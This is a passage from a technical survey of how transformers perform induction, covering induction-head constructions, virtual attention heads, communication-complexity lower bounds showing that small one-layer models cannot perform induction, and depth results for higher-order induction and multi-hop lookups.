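The worked example needed only one head in each layer, whereas the models of Elhage and colleagues typically have 12. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove that one head per layer is enough in general, without MLPs, in a model with twice as many dimensions as a token vector. Their first layer ignores the tokens when choosing where to attend. It can attend only to earlier positions, and each further step back lowers the score by a constant $p$. The share of attention on tokens other than the previous one is then at most $e^{-p}$, and the model's error shrinks in proportion but never reaches zero, because a softmax gives every position some weight. *The Transformer Cookbook* accordingly lists exact retrieval of the previous position only for idealised attention, which puts all its weight on the highest scores.

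The error bound of Wang and colleagues doesn't grow with the length of the text, partly because their target is itself a softmax-weighted average of the matching continuations. Copying one particular token is harder in a long text. If a single match has an attention score of 10 and every other position has a score of 0, the match gets 91 per cent of the attention in a text of 2,048 tokens and about 2 per cent in a text of a million. The match's score has to grow with the logarithm of the length to keep its share of the attention constant.

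Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, give another construction, for text in which some patterns hold in every sequence and others in only one. They generate characters from a bigram table estimated from Shakespeare, except after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same character, which is drawn anew for each sequence, so the model can learn it only from earlier text in that sequence. Two-layer transformers with one head and an MLP in each layer predicted these characters with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were fixed in advance and 95 per cent when they varied between sequences. One-layer models reached around 55 per cent.

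The construction itself stores associations as sums of outer products. If the vectors $u_k$ are orthogonal and have length 1, the matrix $\sum_k v_k u_k^\top$ turns each $u_k$ into its partner $v_k$. Random vectors in many dimensions come close to this, with dot products on the order of $1/\sqrt d$ between different vectors. Let $e_k$ be the embedding of token $k$, $u_k$ its unembedding vector and $p_t$ a position vector, which this model adds to the embedding at position $t$. Then the weights are

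$$
W_{QK}^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad
W_{QK}^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} e_k\, (R\, e_k)^\top, \qquad
W_O^2 = \sum_k u_k\, (W_V^2\, e_k)^\top .
$$

$Q$ is the set of possible triggers, and $R = W_{OV}^1$ and $W_V^2$ are fixed random matrices. In the first layer, position $t$ attends to position $t-1$ and copies its contents through $R$. If token $b$ follows token $a$, the position of $b$ then holds $e_b + p_t + R(e_a + p_{t-1})$. When $a$ appears again, its embedding matches $R e_a$ in the second layer, so the head attends to the position of $b$. The output matrix turns $W_V^2 e_b$ into $u_b$, which raises the logit of $b$.

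The matrix $R$ replaces the predecessor block of the worked example. A random matrix turns $e_a$ into a vector nearly orthogonal to $e_a$ and to all the other embeddings, so the model can store the current token and the previous token in the same dimensions and still distinguish them. The resulting matching table $W$ is close to the identity on the triggers.

The experiments, however, typically used 256 positions and 65 characters in 128 dimensions, so the vectors can't all be orthogonal. Scaling up the matrices to sharpen the attention also scales up the stray products between these vectors. Bietti and colleagues assume there are enough dimensions for the right associations to outweigh the stray products, and they don't bound the error.

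Their experiments also show that an induction head does not necessarily work on every token. In a model trained with fixed triggers, the second-layer head was active only after those triggers. With random triggers, it was active for every repeated character. The matching table can hold an entry for every token, but it holds only the entries learned in training.

The matrix $W_{QK}^1$ needs a separate term for each position, so the construction works only up to length $T$. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) avoids this limit by using relative positions. Its construction associates each token in $Q$ with a single vector that represents "one step back", so the number of terms no longer depends on $T$.

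### Pointer arithmetic

Elhage and colleagues describe a second algorithm for models whose position vectors enter the residual stream, as they do in the model of Bietti and colleagues. It reverses the order of the steps and uses Q-composition. In "fep dax wug fep dax", a first-layer head at the final "dax" attends to the earlier "dax" at position 2 and copies its position vector, $p_2$. The second-layer query turns $p_2$ into $p_3$, which is a rotation if the position vectors are sinusoidal. The second-layer head then attends to position 3 and copies "wug".

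This route has complications that K-composition avoids. The current "dax" matches itself just as strongly as it matches the earlier one, so the first-layer head must be biased against attending to its own position. If the word has two earlier occurrences, the head copies the average of their position vectors. The position after each occurrence then gets only about half the score of a single match, whereas with a previous-token head every match keeps its full score.

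The algorithm is unavailable to the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, because their position vectors never enter the residual stream.

### Matching more than one preceding token

An induction head that compares only one token gives the same score to two continuations of the same word. Suppose the text contains "fep dax wug", then "kip dax zot", and ends with "fep dax". Both "wug" and "zot" follow "dax", so both get a score of 10. To score "wug" higher, the head must also compare the word before the current one with the word two places before the source. This requires a term of the form $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$, in which one first-layer pattern supplies the query with the previous token and another supplies the key with the token two back. If this term also adds 10 for a match, "wug" scores 20 and "zot" scores 10.

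Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose. In their corrected analysis, two of the induction heads in their main example also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The blog post *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tests a publicly available two-layer attention-only model on texts of this kind, made of random tokens. The model gave the correct continuation an average probability of 0.065 and the rival 0.013. The advantage shrank as the number of shared tokens between the distinguishing token and the continuation grew. When the repeated sequence was five tokens long, including the continuation, the probabilities were 0.052 and 0.044. At six tokens, the rival was slightly more likely, with the correct continuation at 0.047 and the rival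 at 0.049.

The post traces this to a first-layer head that spreads its attention over the previous four or five tokens, attending most to the token two positions back. The post identifies this head by replacing the last occurrence of the distinguishing token with its rival, then restoring individual heads' attention patterns from the original run. Both this head and the previous-token head mattered for three-token sequences, while this head mattered most for sequences of four and five tokens.

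Spreading attention in this way is efficient but weak. If a token makes up a fifth of the head's output at both the current position and the source, a match adds only a twenty-fifth of what it would add with full attention. The average also holds little information about token order. In another test in the same post, the final tokens matched an earlier stretch only if their order was ignored, and the model still strongly favoured that stretch's continuation. The post presents this result as suggestive rather than conclusive.

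A model can preserve the order of earlier tokens by using separate heads for separate distances. Wang and colleagues prove that two attention-only layers can approximate matching on the last $n-1$ tokens, with a number of first-layer heads proportional to $n$. In their model, each head's attention falls off exponentially with distance, so the model must combine heads to pick out the token exactly two or three places back. With MLPs and layer normalisation, two first-layer heads can be enough for any fixed number of tokens, according to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025).

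### Virtual attention heads

The 144 remaining terms in the logits come from V-composition. Elhage and colleagues call each of them a virtual attention head. The virtual head made from $g$ and $h$ has its own attention pattern, $A^h A^g$, and its own OV matrix, $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$. Its pattern adds up the two-step routes between positions:

$$(A^h A^g)_{ij} = \sum_{k} A^h_{ik} A^g_{kj} .$$

If both heads attend to the previous token, for instance, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend exactly two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already supply whatever is useful about attending two back. Heads can also combine in more abstract ways. If one attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, the virtual head would attend to the subject of the previous clause.

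Virtual heads could also suit small tasks. An ordinary head has one attention pattern and 64 dimensions for carrying information, which is a lot for a task like recording whether the text is in the past tense. The number of virtual heads also grows quickly with depth. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads and 9,504 virtual heads that each combine two ordinary ones. But they all share the weights of the 144 ordinary heads, so training can't adjust them independently.

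V-composition with its own previous-token head would make an induction head's predictions worse. In the worked example, the position of "wug" also holds its predecessor, "dax". If the second-layer head copied the predecessor block along with the token block, it would raise the logit of "dax", the most recent word in the input.

To measure how much the virtual heads contribute in their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues had to remove terms that exist only in the expanded formula. They did it by running the model several times on the same text:

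1. In a normal run, they record all the attention patterns.
2. They run the model again with those patterns held fixed. They save each head's output but add zeros to the stream in its place, so the loss reflects the direct path alone.
3. In the next run, they add the outputs saved in step 2. Each head computed those from the bare token embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and the single-head terms. They save the new outputs as well.
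4. Adding the outputs saved in step 3 brings in the virtual heads, which for two layers restores the full model.

The difference in loss between the last two runs is the contribution of the virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues call it a "pretty small marginal effect" and conclude that the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer, should be studied first. They think virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

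The measurement covers only V-composition. Holding the attention patterns fixed preserves the effects of Q- and K-composition on them, so the induction heads still attend to the right tokens in step 2, even though no head receives any output from the previous layer.

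## Why a small one-layer model cannot perform induction

An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which a one-layer model doesn't have. Such a model might still get the right answers another way, but Sanford and colleagues rule this out for models whose size grows more slowly than the length of the text.

### The task and the model

The input is a sequence of tokens $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$. For each position $i$, let $j$ be the last position before $i$ that holds the same token. The correct output at $i$ is $\sigma_{j+1}$, or a special symbol $\bot$ if the token has not occurred before. For "fep dax wug fep dax", the outputs are $\bot$, $\bot$, $\bot$, "dax" and "wug". A model solves the task for length $n$ if it gets every output right on every input of that length.

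The theorem covers a much wider class of models than attention-only transformers. Each head may compute its queries, keys and values with any functions of a position and the vector at that position. Another arbitrary function turns the final vector at each position into an output token. Only the softmax average has a fixed form. The model has $p$ bits of precision if rounding the queries, keys, values and head outputs to $p$ bits never changes an output token.

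### The INDEX game

The proof turns the model into a strategy for a game called INDEX. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and Bob holds an index $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, without knowing his index, and Bob must then name the bit $a_{i^*}$.

Alice needs to send at least $k$ bits to be sure that Bob succeeds. If she sends fewer, there are fewer possible messages than the $2^k$ possible strings, so two strings share a message. Those strings differ in at least one place. If Bob's index points there, he gives the same answer for both strings and is wrong about one of them.

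To use the model, the players interleave their information into a text of $n = 2k+1$ tokens:

$$m_1\; a_1\; m_2\; a_2\; \dots\; m_k\; a_k\; ?$$

Bob sets $m_{i^*}$ to "?" and all his other tokens to 0. The only "?" before the final one is then $m_{i^*}$, and the token after it is $a_{i^*}$. A model that solves induction therefore outputs the bit Bob needs.

Neither player knows the whole text, but together they can work out what each head produces at the last position. Split the softmax sums by who knows the tokens:

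$$\text{head output} = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}.$$

$Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores at Alice's positions, and $A$ is the sum of the values there, each multiplied by its exponentiated score. $B$ and $Z_B$ are the corresponding sums over Bob's positions and the final "?". Alice can compute her two sums alone, because the query always comes from the same "?", and each key and value depends on only one token and its position.

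Alice sends Bob the average $A/Z_A$, which has $d$ entries, and the number $\ln Z_A$. Bob recovers $A$ and $Z_A$ from these, adds his own sums, and divides to get the head's output. If Alice rounds her numbers to within $2^{-3p}$, the error in that output is at most $2^{-p}$. She sends these numbers for all $h$ heads in the same message, and Bob applies the output function himself.

Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, put the length of such a message at no more than $3hdp$ bits. It has to be at least $k$ bits long, so

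$$hdp \;\ge\; \frac{k}{3} = \frac{n-1}{6}.$$

### An instance with three bits

Suppose Alice holds 101 and Bob's index is 2. The text is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?", and the right answer is 0. Take one head with one-dimensional values and these settings, the same at every position:

| Token | Exponentiated score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ? | 3 | 0 |

Alice's tokens are 1, 0 and 1, so $Z_A = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5$ and $A = 2 - 1 + 2 = 3$. She sends $A/Z_A = 0.6$ and $\ln Z_A \approx 1.609$. Bob's tokens are 0, "?" and 0. Together with the final "?", they give $Z_B = 8$ and $B = -2$. He computes $(0.6 \times 5 - 2)/(5 + 8) = 1/13$, which is the head's output.

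If Alice held 110 instead, she would send the same two numbers and the head would again output 1/13, but the right answer would be 1. No output function, however complicated, can give different answers for the same input. Scores that vary with position could separate these two strings. But for $k$ bits, the heads would have to distinguish $2^k$ strings, and the numbers they pass on can hold only about $hdp$ bits.

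### Why the argument fails for two layers

When the vocabulary has at most $n$ tokens, a two-layer model can solve the task with a constant number of heads and dimensions and a precision on the order of $\log n$ bits. For a text of a million tokens, a one-layer model must have a size of at least about 167,000 by the theorem, whereas $\log_2 n$ is about 20.

The proof doesn't extend to two layers. After a previous-token head has run, the vector at Alice's position for $a_i$ also holds Bob's token $m_i$. Alice doesn't know that token, so she can't compute the position's key for the second layer without first hearing from Bob. If the rules let Bob speak first, INDEX becomes easy, because he can send his index in about $\log_2 k$ bits and Alice can reply with one bit.

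### What counts as one layer

The theorem still holds if a per-token MLP follows the attention layer, because the MLP is part of the output function, which the theorem allows to be arbitrary. It also holds if an MLP processes each token before the attention layer. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that a similar short exchange works however the players divide the text. The paper uses this to prove that deciding whether two strings are equal also requires linear size in a one-layer model, but only logarithmic size in a two-layer model.

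A one-layer model can avoid this limit if its embedding already contains the previous token. Each of Alice's positions would then hold one of Bob's tokens from the start, as it does after the first layer of a two-layer model, and a single head could match the marker and copy the bit. Olsson and colleagues trained models with "smeared" keys, which similarly mix in the previous position's key. The theorem therefore concerns how many times a model can combine information from different positions, and an architecture can do some of that combining outside its attention layers.

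### The bound for a realistic model

A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a size of 147,456. A context of 2,048 tokens has room for 1,023 pairs, so Alice has to convey 1,023 bits in a message that can hold about 442,000 bits. The theorem therefore does not rule out induction by such a model.

The margin shrinks if the proof uses a real vocabulary. Alice's tokens can be anything except the marker, so with a 50,000-token vocabulary each one carries 15.6 bits, and 1,023 of them carry about 16,000. A head of the kind Elhage and colleagues use also reads only 64 numbers from each position, not 768, so Alice can send 65 numbers per head, or about 37,000 bits in total at 48 bits each. The bound then begins to exclude the model at a context length of about 4,800 tokens, compared with about 57,000 if each head counts as 768-dimensional. Either way, the bound does not explain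 why one-layer models fail to learn induction at 2,048 tokens.

The theorem also requires the model to be right on every input, including texts built from a thousand near-identical pairs. A model below the bound could still be right on nearly all ordinary text.

### Unlimited precision

Communication arguments place no limit on a model with unlimited precision, because one number can then encode an entire text. Suppose a head gives every position the same score, and its value at position $j$ is the token's number times $B^j$, for some large base $B$. Up to a known factor, the head's output is then a single number whose base-$B$ digits are the tokens of the text. An unrestricted output function could compute any answer from that number.

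A bound for unlimited precision therefore has to restrict the output network as well. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) does this for function composition. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a general method in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*. They divide the input positions into two groups. Fixing the values in one group leaves a yes-or-no function of the values in the other. The split-VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which these functions produce every possible pattern of answers, over all ways of dividing the positions.

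On the interleaved text, each of Alice's strings defines a function from Bob's index to the answer. Her $2^k$ strings produce all $2^k$ patterns of answers on his $k$ indices, so the split-VC dimension is at least $k$. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the largest of three quantities (the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the number of parameters in the output MLP) must be at least some fixed positive power of this dimension. So a small one-layer model can't perform induction even with unlimited precision. The theorem doesn't specify the power, so it can't be used to calculate a minimum model size for a particular context length.

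### Attention-only models need many heads

An attention-only model has no output MLP, and this makes an explicit figure possible. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of 0 minus the logit of 1 at the final "?". With $h$ heads,

$$\Delta = C + \sum_{t=1}^{h} \frac{A_t + B_t}{Z_{A,t} + Z_{B,t}},$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are now single numbers, the two players' contributions to this difference before division. The constant $C$ is the contribution of the direct path.

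With one head, the cancellation that rules out two-bit parity applies again, with Alice's string and Bob's index in place of the two bits. If $G$ is $\Delta$ times its denominator, then for two-bit strings

$$G(01, 1) + G(10, 2) = G(01, 2) + G(10, 1).$$

Both answers on the left should be 0 and both on the right should be 1, so a single head fails on a text of only five tokens, at any dimension or precision.

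For more heads, multiply $\Delta$ by all the denominators. Each of Bob's $k$ indices then gives a polynomial of degree at most $h$ in the $2h$ numbers that Alice's string determines. To be right for every string, the $k$ polynomials must between them produce all $2^k$ combinations of signs. Warren's theorem, which Rajaraman and colleagues use to count the functions that $h$ heads can compute, allows at most $(2ek)^{2h}$ combinations when $k \ge 2h$, where $e \approx 2.718$. It follows that

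$$k \le 2h \log_2(2ek).$$

With 12 heads, this fails at 250 pairs, so a one-layer attention-only model with that many heads can't perform exact induction on every text of 501 tokens, whatever its dimension or precision. This length is well within the 2,048-token context, where the size bound excluded nothing. The difference comes from the missing MLP, since a large enough MLP after the attention layer could combine the heads in ways this count doesn't cover.

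### Composing two functions

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies the same kind of argument to questions that chain two facts. In its opening example, the prompt contains the facts that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771, and the model must give the birthday of Frédéric's father. Formally, the text lists the values of two functions $g$ and $f$ on $n$ items, and the model must output $f(g(x))$ for a given $x$.

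The game now has three players. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$ and Xavier has to give the answer. Grace can send Xavier any number of bits, so he can learn $g(x)$ from her. Faye doesn't know $g(x)$, so her message must let him find the value of $f$ at any point. There are $n^n$ possible functions $f$, so she needs $n \log_2 n$ bits. A single layer lets her send only $h(d+1)p$ bits, and if this is less than $n \log_2 n$, the layer must sometimes be wrong.

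The theorem also bounds the error rate. If Faye's message falls $R$ bits short and the functions are random, the probability of a wrong answer is at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$. A layer with half the required capacity therefore gives a wrong answer at least one time in six. This lower bound never exceeds one in three, even for a tiny layer. For a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit precision, it applies only when the functions have at least about 11,000 items. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only to a single layer, and only to domains larger than the layer's parameters.

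The argument does not count Grace's help, so $g$ adds almost nothing to the difficulty. Peng and colleagues note that the hard part is evaluating $f$. They also note that the argument covers prompts that list birthplaces and end with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token.

### Lookups that one small layer can do

Whether a small layer can look something up depends on where the relevant information is. Consider a text of $N$ tokens followed by a number $q$, where the model must output the $q$-th token. This is also INDEX, but Bhattamishra and colleagues construct a one-layer transformer that solves it with width and precision on the order of $\log N$. The lower-bound argument doesn't apply here because Bob's index is now the final token, from which the heads compute their query. Alice doesn't know the query, so she can't compute her sums.

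The construction assigns each number a vector in about $\log N$ dimensions. Each vector's dot product with itself is at least 3/4, and its dot product with any other vector is at most 1/4. The model uses these vectors both for the positions and for $q$, and multiplies the scores by $\eta$. The right position gets at least three quarters of the attention if $e^{\eta/2} \ge 3N$, so for 2,048 tokens $\eta = 17.5$ is enough. A feed-forward network then reads off the token with the most weight in the average.

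Strobl and colleagues ask the same question about function evaluation. The text gives the values of a function on $N$ keys and ends with one of the keys, and the model must output that key's value. They compare several ways of writing down the function. Here they are for a function with $f(0)=2$, $f(1)=2$, $f(2)=3$ and $f(3)=1$, with 2 as the final key:

| Format | Text before the final key | Is one small layer enough? |
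|---|---|---|
| Values only, in key order | 2 2 3 1 | yes |
| Key and value in one position, any order | (0,2) (2,3) (1,2) (3,1) | yes |
| Key, then value, keys in order | 0 2 1 2 2 3 3 1 | yes |
| Key, then value, keys in any order | 0 2 2 3 1 2 3 1 | no |

"Small" here means that the product $hdp$ grows no faster than a power of $\log N$. The three positive constructions need only one head, four dimensions and on the order of $\log N$ bits. They represent the numbers as evenly spaced points on a circle and use idealised attention that puts all its weight on the highest score.

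In the second format, each position holds a point for the key and a point for the value. The final key, 2, is the point (−1, 0). Its dot products with the keys 0, 2, 1 and 3 are −1, 1, 0 and 0, so the head attends to the pair (2,3) and copies the value 3. In the first and third formats, the position determines the key, so the model can store the key in the position vector. Each value's position then holds both halves of the pair, as in the second format.

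Only in the last format are the key and its value in different positions, with nothing at the value's position to indicate the key. Induction has the same layout, since the model has to find a token and copy its neighbour. For this format Strobl and colleagues adapt the INDEX proof and obtain

$$hdp \ge \tfrac13 N \log_2 N .$$

The one-layer completion of "R" to "Ralph" is a lookup in the second format. It needs no previous-token head because the tokenizer has already combined "R" and the text that follows it into a single token.

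A small one-layer model fails on Peng and colleagues' Einstein example for a related reason. The final token is a question mark or "born", so the query comes from a position that doesn't contain the name. Adding a layer can fix either problem. K-composition can bring the key to the value's position in the last format, and Q-composition can bring the name to the final token in the Einstein question. Strobl and colleagues handle the last format using two layers with one head each, seven dimensions and on the order of $\log N$ bits.

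One large layer can also handle the last format. The construction uses a single head with $2N+2$ dimensions to copy the entire text into the final position, one token per dimension, and an MLP of size polynomial in $N$ to look up the answer. The construction's size matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. It relies on softmax weights that vary smoothly with the token. With idealised attention, no one-layer model of any size can do the task once $N$ is at least 4.

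Strobl and colleagues' training runs follow the same pattern. With 100 keys and each key and value in one position, the best one-layer runs reached 100 per cent accuracy with eight dimensions per token. With 20 keys, and keys and values in separate positions and in any order, the best one-layer run reached 69.8 per cent, while a two-layer run reached 100 per cent. The theorem can't explain the one-layer result, because for 20 keys it requires a size of only 29, and one head with 32 dimensions exceeds that even at one bit of precision. They suggest that the MLPs in these runs may have been too small for the copying construction.

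### Rewriting MLPs as attention layers

So far "one layer" has meant one attention layer, with or without an MLP. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) shows that attention heads can implement an MLP, so counting depth this way can be misleading.

The construction replaces each neuron with one attention head whose inner dimension is 1. The neuron's input $x$ is a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, and its activation function is SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$. The head can attend only to the current position, with a score of 0, and to an added "bias" token, with a score of $-x$. The softmax therefore gives the current position a weight of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The value at the current position is $x$ times the neuron's output vector, and the bias token's value is zero, so the head's output is $x/(1+e^{-x})$ times that vector, the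 same as the neuron's. For $x = 2$, the weight is 0.881 and the output is 1.762 times the vector.

A rescaled SiLU can approximate the other common activation functions, staying within 0.0203 of GeLU and coming arbitrarily close to ReLU. An ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, each made up of attention and an MLP, can therefore be rewritten as an attention-only transformer with $2L$ layers.

The conversion would add 49,152 heads to each layer of GPT-3, which has 96. These heads also need an unusual mask that hides all other positions. Huben and Morris show how to approximate such a mask through the weights alone, but they estimate that doing so in GPT-2 would require adding about 1.6 billion to certain attention scores, and they expect this to interfere with training.

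A one-layer transformer with an MLP can be converted into a two-layer attention-only model, but this doesn't help it perform induction. The heads that replace the MLP don't move information between positions, so the second layer is still a per-token function and the bound of Sanford and colleagues still applies. The bound stops applying only if the second layer attends across positions, using information that the first layer has moved.

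## Longer patterns, repeated lookups and models deeper than two layers

Ordinary induction matches a single token and does one lookup. Harder versions of the task, which require matching a longer pattern or chaining several lookups, can test whether layers beyond the second add anything comparable to what the second adds. Other components can replace the extra layers for matching longer patterns, but provably can't for some chains of lookups unless the model grows with the length of the text.

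### Matching the last k tokens

A $k$th-order induction head attends to the positions whose preceding $k$ tokens match the last $k$ tokens of the text. If it copies equally from all of them, it predicts each token in proportion to how often that token followed the same $k$ tokens earlier. This is close to the best possible prediction for a Markov chain of order $k$ whose probabilities the model has to infer from the text.

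*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attention-only model can do this with either more heads or more layers. A two-layer model can use $k$ heads in the first layer, each attending a different distance back. In a model with one head per layer, the first layer copies the token one position back, so every position holds two tokens. The second layer copies the contents of the position two back, which makes four, and the third copies from four back, which makes eight. A source position has to hold its own token and the $k$ before it, so for $k = 7$, three layers gather the tokens and a fourth compares them.

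In general this takes $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$ layers. (The paper's formula omits the final 1, but it would then allow ordinary induction in one layer, whereas the paper's own construction for that case has two.)

They also prove a limit, on the assumption that attention in every layer except the last depends only on positions and not on tokens. If layer $\ell$ has $H_\ell$ heads, the last layer of an $L$-layer attention-only model cannot be a $k$th-order induction head when

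$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k - 2 .$$

With one head per layer, a two-layer model fails for $k \ge 4$ and a three-layer model fails for $k \ge 6$. A two-layer model fails if its first layer has $k-3$ heads or fewer, so the construction with $k$ heads is nearly the best possible under this assumption.

The assumption is least secure for higher-order chains, where the theorem relies on it most. In a two-layer, one-head model trained on chains of order 1, first-layer attention went almost entirely to the previous token, whatever the text. For higher orders, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues saw that attention depended somewhat on the tokens. They also acknowledge that a model might make the right predictions without a $k$th-order induction head.

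### Why normalisation matters

A small example shows what goes wrong with too few heads. Suppose the only tokens are 0 and 1, $k$ is 2, and the single first-layer head gives the older of the two preceding tokens twice the weight of the newer one. For a given query, let $c(0)$ and $c(1)$ be the scores that the two tokens contribute per unit of weight. Then "0 1" scores higher than "0 0" only if $c(1) > c(0)$, and higher than "1 1" only if $c(0) > c(1)$, so no weights satisfy both conditions.

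Here is what happens when the text ends in "0 1" and the second layer compares the head's outputs by their dot product:

| Tokens before the source | Weight on 0 and on 1, in thirds | Dot product with the query (2, 1) | Dot product after scaling both to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 3, 0 | 6 | 0.894 |
| 0 1 | 2, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1, 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1 1 | 0, 3 | 3 | 0.447 |

Without scaling, the wrong pattern, "0 0", gets the highest score because the four vectors lie on a straight line, and a dot product is always largest at one end of a line. Scaling them to length 1 puts them on a circle, where each vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other. The zero-layer model could rank every token's successor first for the same reason.

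Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues use layer normalisation to do this scaling, and need only three layers with one head each, for any $k$. The first layer writes a weighted sum of the last $k$ tokens, with weights that double at each step back. The second layer writes a similar sum for the window that ends one position earlier. The third layer compares the first sum at the current position with the second sum at each source position. The embedding dimension depends on the size of the vocabulary but not on $k$.

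*What One Cannot, Two Can* removes one of these layers. Its first-layer head writes only the sum over the $k$ tokens before position $n$, using powers of 3 as weights. Let $e_x$ be a vector with a 1 in the entry for token $x$ and zeros elsewhere. Up to a constant factor, the head writes

$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i e_{x_{n-i}} .$$

The query needs the window that ends at $n$ itself, so the MLP drops the oldest token and adds the current one:

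$$U_n = V_n - 3^k e_{x_{n-k}} + e_{x_n} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i e_{x_{n-i}} .$$

To do this, the MLP has to identify the oldest token from the sum alone. That token has a weight of at least $3^k$, while every other token has a weight of at most $(3^k - 3)/2$, even if it fills all the other places. For $k = 2$ these bounds are 9 and 3, so a ReLU with a threshold between them can separate the oldest token from the rest. The second layer then compares the normalised $U$ at the current position with the normalised $V$ at each source.

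This is consistent with the 2024 limit, which applies to attention-only models without normalisation, because this model has an MLP and normalisation between its attention layers. It does satisfy the limit's assumption that the first head's attention depends only on position. Elhage and colleagues treated omitting layer normalisation as a superficial simplification, but for this task it can change what a model of a given depth can compute. Their trained models use layer normalisation, so the limit doesn't strictly cover them.

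The weights in both constructions grow exponentially with $k$, which increases the precision they need. *What One Cannot, Two Can* states that on the order of $\log T + k$ bits per parameter are enough for a text of length $T$. Even so, in experiments by Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, standard transformers with one head per layer learned chains up to order 4 with two layers and up to order 8, the highest order tested, with three.

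Adding an MLP and normalisation doesn't remove the need for a second layer. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with both can predict accurately from the last three tokens only if $2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3$, where $p$ is the precision, $H$ the number of heads and $d$ the embedding dimension.

### Chained lookups

The $k$-hop task extends two-hop lookup to $k$ steps. Let $\mathrm{find}(i)$ be the position just after the latest earlier occurrence of the token at $i$. The model applies this function $k$ times and outputs the token it reaches, or $\bot$ if some token along the way has no earlier occurrence.

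A model that made one hop per layer would need $k+1$ layers, including the first layer's previous-token head. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, need only $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$, because every position can do its own lookups at the same time. Take four hops from the last token of this text:

> d e c d b c a b a

The first layer gives each position the previous token, and the second finds the one-hop target, as in an induction head. The second layer also stores the target's position. Four positions in the text have a token that occurred before:

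| Position and token | One hop, after layer 2 | Two hops, after layer 3 | Four hops, after layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, d | 2, e | none | none |
| 6, c | 4, d | 2, e | none |
| 8, b | 6, c | 4, d | none |
| 9, a | 8, b | 6, c | 2, e |

In the third layer, position 9 attends to its one-hop target, position 8, and copies the target stored there, which is position 6. In the fourth layer, it attends to position 6 and copies that position's two-hop target, position 2. The answer is "e". Each further layer doubles the number of hops, so 16 hops take six layers. The models of Elhage and colleagues cannot use this method or the pointer version of induction.

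The construction uses one head per layer and a constant embedding dimension, but its heads may compute queries, keys and values with arbitrary functions of each position's vector, so it is not strictly an attention-only model. The lower bound also allows such functions, which makes it stronger.

Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens drawn from four symbols. Six-layer models performed well up to 16 hops, five-layer models up to 8 and four-layer models up to 4. Some attention patterns closely matched the intermediate targets in the construction, which suggests that the models had learned something like doubling rather than unrelated shortcuts.

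### The conjecture behind the lower bound

The argument that this depth is necessary relies on a model of parallel computing in which many machines each hold a small part of the input. In each round, a machine can compute any function of what is in its memory, but it can send and receive only as much data as that memory can hold.

The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture concerns a network of $N$ nodes that forms either a single ring or two rings of $N/2$ nodes each. The two networks look the same locally, since every node has two neighbours. The conjecture is that the machines need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to tell them apart if each machine's memory is much smaller than the input.

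Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate each attention layer in a constant number of rounds. A shallow, narrow transformer that followed long chains would therefore give a faster method than the conjecture allows. If the conjecture is true, the depth must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. This bound assumes that $k$ grows as a fixed power of the text length (at most its square root) and that the number of heads times the embedding dimension stays sufficiently below $k$.

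The conjecture is widely accepted but unproven. Even if true, it gives only a growth rate, so it doesn't show that three layers are too few for four hops.

### Why the two-party argument stops at one layer

The INDEX proof of Sanford and colleagues turns a small one-layer model into a short message between two players. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that two-layer models cannot, in general, be converted this way, and their small model for comparing two strings shows why.

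To decide whether the two halves of a text are equal, two players holding one half each must exchange about as many bits as a half contains. The two-layer model needs only width and precision logarithmic in the text's length, $N$ tokens. In its first layer, each position in the second half attends to the corresponding position in the first half and copies its token. A feed-forward network then marks each position where the two tokens differ. In the second layer, the last position averages the marks, and the halves are equal if the average is zero. One mismatch changes the average by $1/N$, which takes only about $\log N$ bits to detect.

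If every small two-layer model could be turned into a short conversation between the players, this one would let them compare long strings using fewer bits than the comparison requires, which is impossible. A lower bound for two layers therefore needs different rules about who can communicate with whom.

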